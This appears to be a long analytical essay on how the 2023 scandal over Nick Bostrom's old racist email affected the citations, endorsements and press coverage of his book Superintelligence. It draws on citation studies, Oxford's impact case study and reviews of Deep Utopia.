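The result for male-dominated fields also suggests a small penalty. Widmann and colleagues put computer science, mathematics, engineering and economics in this group, and much of the research on AI risk is in these subjects. But they classified articles by the field of the accused scientist's work, and *Superintelligence* is a philosopher's book that people in many fields cite. Their estimate for male-dominated fields is also too imprecise to rule out a loss of several per cent, and people in those fields may react differently to racism than to sexual misconduct.

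Other differences could make the penalty larger. Bostrom is the book's only author, and the loss in Maimone's study was easier to see when a publication had few authors. Well-known work may also be penalized more, since articles in the top tenth of journals lost 10.52% of their citations in Widmann's study, twice the overall average. The email was about intelligence, which is also a subject of the book, whereas sexual misconduct has no bearing on most scientists' subjects. Some scholars may therefore have lost confidence in the work itself, as Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru think they should. Scholars can also easily replace citations to parts of *Superintelligence* with citations to other work, such as Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper.

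Maimone and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other misconduct that is unrelated to a scholar's research and that people consider worse than scientific misconduct. In their survey of 231 people outside academia, about three-quarters thought sexual misconduct was worse. The survey had no question about a racist email from 1996. Many people would surely condemn it more strongly than scientific misconduct, but others would make allowances for its age and the apology.

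The divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers makes the effect on citations harder to predict. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, and researchers on opposite sides were further apart than usual in the network of co-authors. Ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as bias, probably include more of the people who objected strongly to the email. But they already had less reason to cite a book about superintelligence, so a boycott among them might barely change its citation count.

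Critics may even have increased the book's citation count, because criticising the book normally requires citing it. If the scandal led some ethics researchers to write about Bostrom's ideas, as Gebru and Torres did in their paper on the TESCREAL movements, their citations could outnumber those lost from people who stopped citing him. A useful count would therefore separate safety papers from ethics papers, and citations that rely on the book from those that criticise it.

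The book most likely lost between 0% and about 5% of the citations it would otherwise have received. This is a guess based on different offences, mostly by people in other fields, and a loss of 10% would not be surprising if the book's prominence made the penalty much larger. A collapse in citations is much less likely. Even in Widmann's study, where the misconduct was usually more serious and more recent, accused scientists' earlier work kept about 95% of its expected citations.

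### How recent papers use the book

Papers that cite *Superintelligence* show what researchers still use it for and whether they think citing it needs a comment on Bostrom, but not how many other papers left it out.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) appeared in July 2023, six months after the apology, while Oxford was still investigating. It reviews methods that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could adopt from other dangerous industries. Its references include *Superintelligence* and four other works that Bostrom wrote or edited. The researchers may have chosen many of these works before the apology, but they had time to remove them and did not.

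Jehn and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* as part of the field's history. In their introduction, they credit Bostrom's 2002 paper with introducing the term "existential risk" and list *Superintelligence* with *The Precipice* among the popular books that took the field's ideas to a wider audience. They then say that later researchers criticised the early approach as too simple because it treated each danger separately. They also name Bostrom when they explain that many early researchers had direct connections to transhumanism, but they don't mention the email there, though they easily could have.

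Their analysis also suggests why people may keep citing some of his work. They grouped papers by how many references they shared, and found that most parts of the field still tend to link back to a set of foundational works, probably for definitions. An author who uses "existential risk" in Bostrom's sense has a reason to cite him whatever they think of him. This applies more to his 2002 paper than to *Superintelligence*, although the papers on AI and the foundational works had some of the most references in common.

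El Louadi calls the book the most comprehensive philosophical case for existential risk from superintelligence, but he attacks it, without using the email to do so. A citation database would count his paper the same as one by an admirer.

Gebru had quoted the email when she criticised Yoshua Bengio for citing Bostrom, so Bengio's later work is the most direct test of whether it discouraged a scholar from citing Bostrom again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio and his colleagues released in February 2025, argues for a safer kind of AI that would explain the world without acting in it. It cites *Superintelligence* and a 2012 work by Bostrom.

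## Endorsements and press coverage before and after 2023

*Superintelligence* owed much of its influence to people outside academia. Entrepreneurs recommended it, newspapers reviewed it, and a large foundation named it as a reason for funding work on AI risk. There is little sign that the email led endorsers to take back their praise or journalists to present the book as the work of a discredited man. The book seems less prominent in 2026 than it once was, but its age and Bostrom's change of emphasis explain that better than the email does.

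### The praise of 2014 and 2015

Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014, writing that people needed to be "super careful with AI" and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI later that year, called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Bill Gates said in March 2015 that he highly recommended it. Bostrom still displays all three comments on his website, without dates.

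He also displays praise from scientists. Stuart Russell wrote that Bostrom made a persuasive case that AI's future impact was perhaps the most important issue humans had ever faced. Martin Rees, a past president of the Royal Society, thought the book might change the minds of people who dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. These comments seem to be cover blurbs, which would date them to about 2014.

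Some of the scientists already knew Bostrom. Rees had written the foreword to a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, and Max Tegmark, who called *Superintelligence* a "superb analysis", had written a paper with him in 2005. Russell's comment is probably the most useful for judging the book's argument, because AI was his field. Musk and Gates mostly drew readers to the book.

Bostrom's work on AI risk also had public opponents before 2023. In October 2016 the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He complained that Stephen Hawking, Musk and many Silicon Valley investors found the "alarmist view of AI" persuasive. He began with the physicists who checked in 1945 whether an atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear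 reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for how fast an AI could improve itself, so the comparison helps critics of Bostrom's premise about speed. Because such criticism already existed, a hostile article from after 2023 is evidence of a change only if it draws on the email or the closure.

### Oxford's 2021 impact case study

The Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national research assessment, asks universities to show that their research has changed something outside academia. The results help decide how much public money each university gets. For the 2021 assessment, Oxford's philosophers submitted *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study on FHI's AI research. It is the best single record of what the university thought Bostrom's work had achieved before the scandal.

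Oxford reported sales of more than 250,000 copies, translations into 31 languages and an online audience of over 7 million people. The audience figure seems to come from views of Bostrom's TED talk rather than from readers, since the talk had 4.8 million views on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube, a total of 7 million. Some people will have watched it twice, so the number of viewers is lower than the number of views.

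The claims about government are also weaker than they look. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in March 2016, and the committee later recommended a standing commission on AI. Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, and that committee later recommended more funding for AI doctorates and a requirement that researchers applying for grants show they had thought about misuse. Oxford could show that the advice came before the recommendations, but not that it caused them. Paying for more AI doctorates is also an odd success to claim for a book about the dangers of AI, though some of the new researchers might work on safety.

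Oxford's best evidence for the influence of *Superintelligence* is funding from Open Philanthropy, which had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended the book in its 2015 report on the subject, and in 2016 its chief executive named it as one of the things that had convinced him the risk was important. He wrote this years before Oxford needed evidence for its case study, so he was not simply doing the university a favour. Because the book was one reason among several, Oxford can't credit it with the whole sum.

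The viewing figures and a supporting email from Open Philanthropy both date from October 2020. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising late that year, even though Oxford's philosophers were taking credit for the institute's influence at about the same time.

The case study also suggests that the email could do only limited harm. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for about eight years and had its own reasons for continuing. Even if everyone there had lost all respect for Bostrom, they would not have had to reconsider the grants, because the book had already persuaded them to look at the problem.

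### Whether endorsers took their praise back

In September 2025, Al-Sibai's article for the technology site Futurism, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, described Bostrom as "beloved" by Musk, Gates and Altman. It mentions the "very racist email" but doesn't say that any of the three publicly disowned Bostrom over it, which Al-Sibai would have had an obvious reason to mention. But the article supports its description of Altman by linking to his 2015 blog post, so the article is poor evidence of what he thinks now.

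A retraction by Musk or Gates would have made news, but a less famous endorser could stop recommending the book and hardly anybody would notice. Bostrom's website doesn't show whether this happened, because he chooses what goes on it and has no reason to remove an old compliment when its author comes to think less of him.

The praise on the site needs sorting by date for the same reason. The comments from Altman, Gates, Russell and Rees are evidence of the book's reputation long before the apology. The statistician Nate Silver's remark that every paragraph "has like six ideas embedded within it" is harder to date. It sounds like something he said in an interview, and it may be recent, since he published a book dealing partly with AI risk in 2024. Without a date, it isn't evidence that anyone praised *Superintelligence* after learning of the email.

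The comments on *Deep Utopia* are more informative, since that book came out 14 months after the apology. Musk's comment is only "Yeah" and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's is "Wow." The Oxford professor Guy Kahane called the book fun and important, so at least one Oxford academic was willing to praise Bostrom in public after the university had condemned his email. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz called it brilliant, though he may have been inclined to like it because Bostrom discusses his work at length.

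Musk is the only person quoted in praise of both books. Gates, Altman, Russell, Rees and Tegmark are quoted only for the first. They may have been avoiding association with Bostrom, but a long philosophical book about leisure and meaning is also less relevant to their interests than a warning about AI. Once Altman was running a company that builds AI, he also had less reason to promote Bostrom.

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, while the much smaller Ideapress published *Deep Utopia*. A university press might have been wary of Bostrom after January 2023. It might equally have been wary of a 500-page mixture of lectures, handouts and animal fables. Or Bostrom may have wanted a publisher that would print the book unchanged.

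At least one prominent endorser, Olle Haggstrom, turned against some of Bostrom's later work. Bostrom's site quotes Haggstrom as saying that *Superintelligence* might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides. Haggstrom responded angrily to Bostrom's 2026 paper because of what it argued, not because of the email.

Oxford has also given Bostrom a platform again. On 13 May 2026 he led a discussion on life and purpose after superintelligence for the university's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme, led by the physicist Shivaji Sondhi. Other speakers that year included the economist Roger Myerson and the physicist David Deutsch. Anders Sandberg leads the programme's research and Toby Ord is an affiliate, so Bostrom may owe the invitation to old friends more than to any change in the university's view of him. Even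 so, a programme bearing Oxford's name advertised him three years after the Faculty Board had rejected his views.

The University of Oxford's admiring page for journalists, *Professor Nick Bostrom*, probably dates from well before the scandal and was never updated, so it is not the same kind of evidence. It lists 22 languages for translations of all his writings, but Oxford's own case study had a higher figure for *Superintelligence* alone by 2020.

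### Press coverage from 2024 to 2026

In January 2023, Vice and other outlets mentioned Bostrom's standing as an AI thinker and his racist email in the same headline. Later interviewers often left the email out. UnHerd (2023) published a video interview with him that November, three months after Oxford cleared him. Its written introduction describes him as having anticipated the rise of AI decades ago and does not mention the email.

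Much of the coverage in 2024 was about *Deep Utopia*. Cuthbertson interviewed Bostrom for the Independent in *AI and the meaning of life*, just as FHI was closing. He called *Superintelligence* "seminal" and credited it with bringing existential risk from AI into the mainstream. He also reported the closure and quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who mocked the institute's subject, not Bostrom's conduct, by joking that humanity's future was evidently no longer in doubt.

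Other writers discussed only the book. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* objected that even a very rich society would still be short of land and of goods people want for their status, such as tickets to the most popular events. The reviewer in The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) enjoyed the jokes but thought Bostrom had jammed four or five books into one. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Hammerton (2024) called the book a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment. Twenty-two months after the apology, he still judged it against Bostrom's 2014 book, warning readers not to expect "the power, focus, and impact of *Superintelligence*".

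Two other articles covered Bostrom's career and his views on AI. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reported FHI's closure and took its explanation from Sandberg's final report, so it cited bureaucracy and did not mention the email. Christian's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, also published in Futurism, covered the paper on when to launch superintelligence in May 2026.

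These articles and Al-Sibai's treat the two events as follows:

| Article | Date | Subject | Mentions the email? | Mentions the closure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 2024, probably before the closure | *Deep Utopia* | No | No |
| Cuthbertson | April 2024 | *Deep Utopia* | No | Yes |
| The Decoder | 2024 | The closure | No | Yes |
| The Spectator Australia | June 2024 | *Deep Utopia* | No | No |
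| Hammerton | November 2024 | *Deep Utopia* | No | No |
| Al-Sibai | September 2025 | His views on AI | Yes | Yes |
| Christian | May 2026 | His views on AI | No | No |

Of seven articles, one mentions the email and three mention the closure. None of the writers gives either event as a reason to believe or doubt what Bostrom says about AI. Al-Sibai, who mentions both, calls the email affair "a minor controversy" and moves straight on to his predictions.

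Seven articles are not a representative sample, and four of them are about a book that isn't about AI risk. The podcasts look similar, though. The topics listed for a July 2024 interview on Nonzero, the journalist Robert Wright's programme, include whether Bostrom had "flipped on AI doom", but not the email or the closure. The chapter headings of The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* don't include them either, though either could have come up in passing.

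Bostrom's critics remembered the email for longer. A long Guardian article in April 2024 connected Bostrom, the institute and their ideas. Cherwell, Oxford's student paper, made the same connection in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The Center for Genetics and Society called effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism a "bouquet of pernicious ideologies", and thought them worse when combined with AI. BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors* more mildly described FHI as a powerhouse of controversial ideas in bioethics.

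Nearly all of this hostile coverage came when FHI closed, and most of it concerned eugenics and longtermism. The closure gave critics a news story in which to bring up the email. Reviews of *Deep Utopia* gave them much less reason to mention it, and when journalists wrote about Bostrom's 2026 paper, his willingness to risk extinction was a more obvious target for criticism than the email.

Bostrom has probably recovered less fully than the friendly coverage suggests. Journalists who interview an author about a new book usually want to talk about the book, and an editor who found the email unforgivable might not commission a review. Invitations that were never sent can't be counted either. Still, the articles show that a writer could discuss his ideas at length in a national newspaper or an academic journal without feeling obliged to address the email first.

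Reviewers of *Deep Utopia* sometimes thought of scandals other than Bostrom's own. In his *Book Review* of it on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wondered whether a lecture hall whose name changes from Philip Morris to Exxon to Enron was a joke about effective altruism's dealings with FTX. He also attributed the book's strangeness to success, writing that Bostrom "got famous and decided he didn't need to pretend to be normal anymore". Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, a friendly feature, calls him "infamous", but as a prophet of AI doom.

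The closure has had a more lasting effect on how journalists introduce him. The Economist could still call Bostrom a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Al-Sibai calls him a former Oxford professor, as does IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (late November 2026). "Former" suggests nothing disreputable, and the Oxford name in the headline still lends him authority. But readers who have never heard of him may take his new work a little less seriously now that he has no current Oxford post.

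### Why the book is less prominent

In his article, Christian introduces Bostrom as the man behind the simulation argument, calls AI his "new hot topic" and traces his warnings about it to 2019, but never mentions *Superintelligence*. In 2024 The Economist did refer to Bostrom's previous book, but attributed to it an estimate that humanity had a one-in-six chance of destruction within a century. That estimate comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Both writers seem to have forgotten Bostrom's book or confused it with another, rather than avoided it because of the controversy.

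That is normal for a book of its age, particularly on a subject that has changed so much. Bostrom wrote it before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and his examples feature machines that pursue one goal without limit, like the AI in the paperclip factory. Systems trained on vast amounts of human writing don't obviously fit that description. The book also has little to offer readers who are worried about losing their jobs in the next few years.

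The field no longer needs one book to introduce it. In 2015 Open Philanthropy could refer people to *Superintelligence* because there was little else like it. In its closing statement, quoted by BioEdge, FHI noted that AI companies, government agencies and non-profits now pursue topics that once barely survived on the margins of a philosophy department. Bostrom similarly writes on his website that FHI "essentially served its purpose".

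Journalists looking for the case that AI will kill everyone now have Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a newer book whose title states its conclusion. When Steven Levy interviewed Bostrom for Wired in 2026, the book came up as an argument for Bostrom to answer. Bostrom said he had been "irked" by people who told AI developers they were going to kill other people's children, and repeated his paper's reply to the book. Levy objected that in the doomers' scenario there would be no more people after that. Bostrom said this had obviously concerned him, but the paper dealt with a different question.

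The exchange puts Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, on the opposite side from the people most alarmed about superintelligence. Someone campaigning for a ban on it has a clear reason to quote Yudkowsky and Soares instead of Bostrom, even if they have never heard of the email. According to Christian's headline, Bostrom warns that extinction is "a Risk We Have to Take". This is cruder than the paper, but many people will have heard of the paper that way.

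Likewise, a teacher choosing readings for an AI safety course in 2026 could leave out *Superintelligence* because of the email, because the book predates language models, because newer books are easier to read (the Telegraph called it "a damn hard read"), or because Bostrom's current position makes him an awkward spokesman for caution. The date of the removal would help identify the reason. If a course dropped the book in the spring of 2023, the email could well be the reason, although ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier. If the course kept the book until 2026, the teacher had already decided that the email was no reason to remove it.
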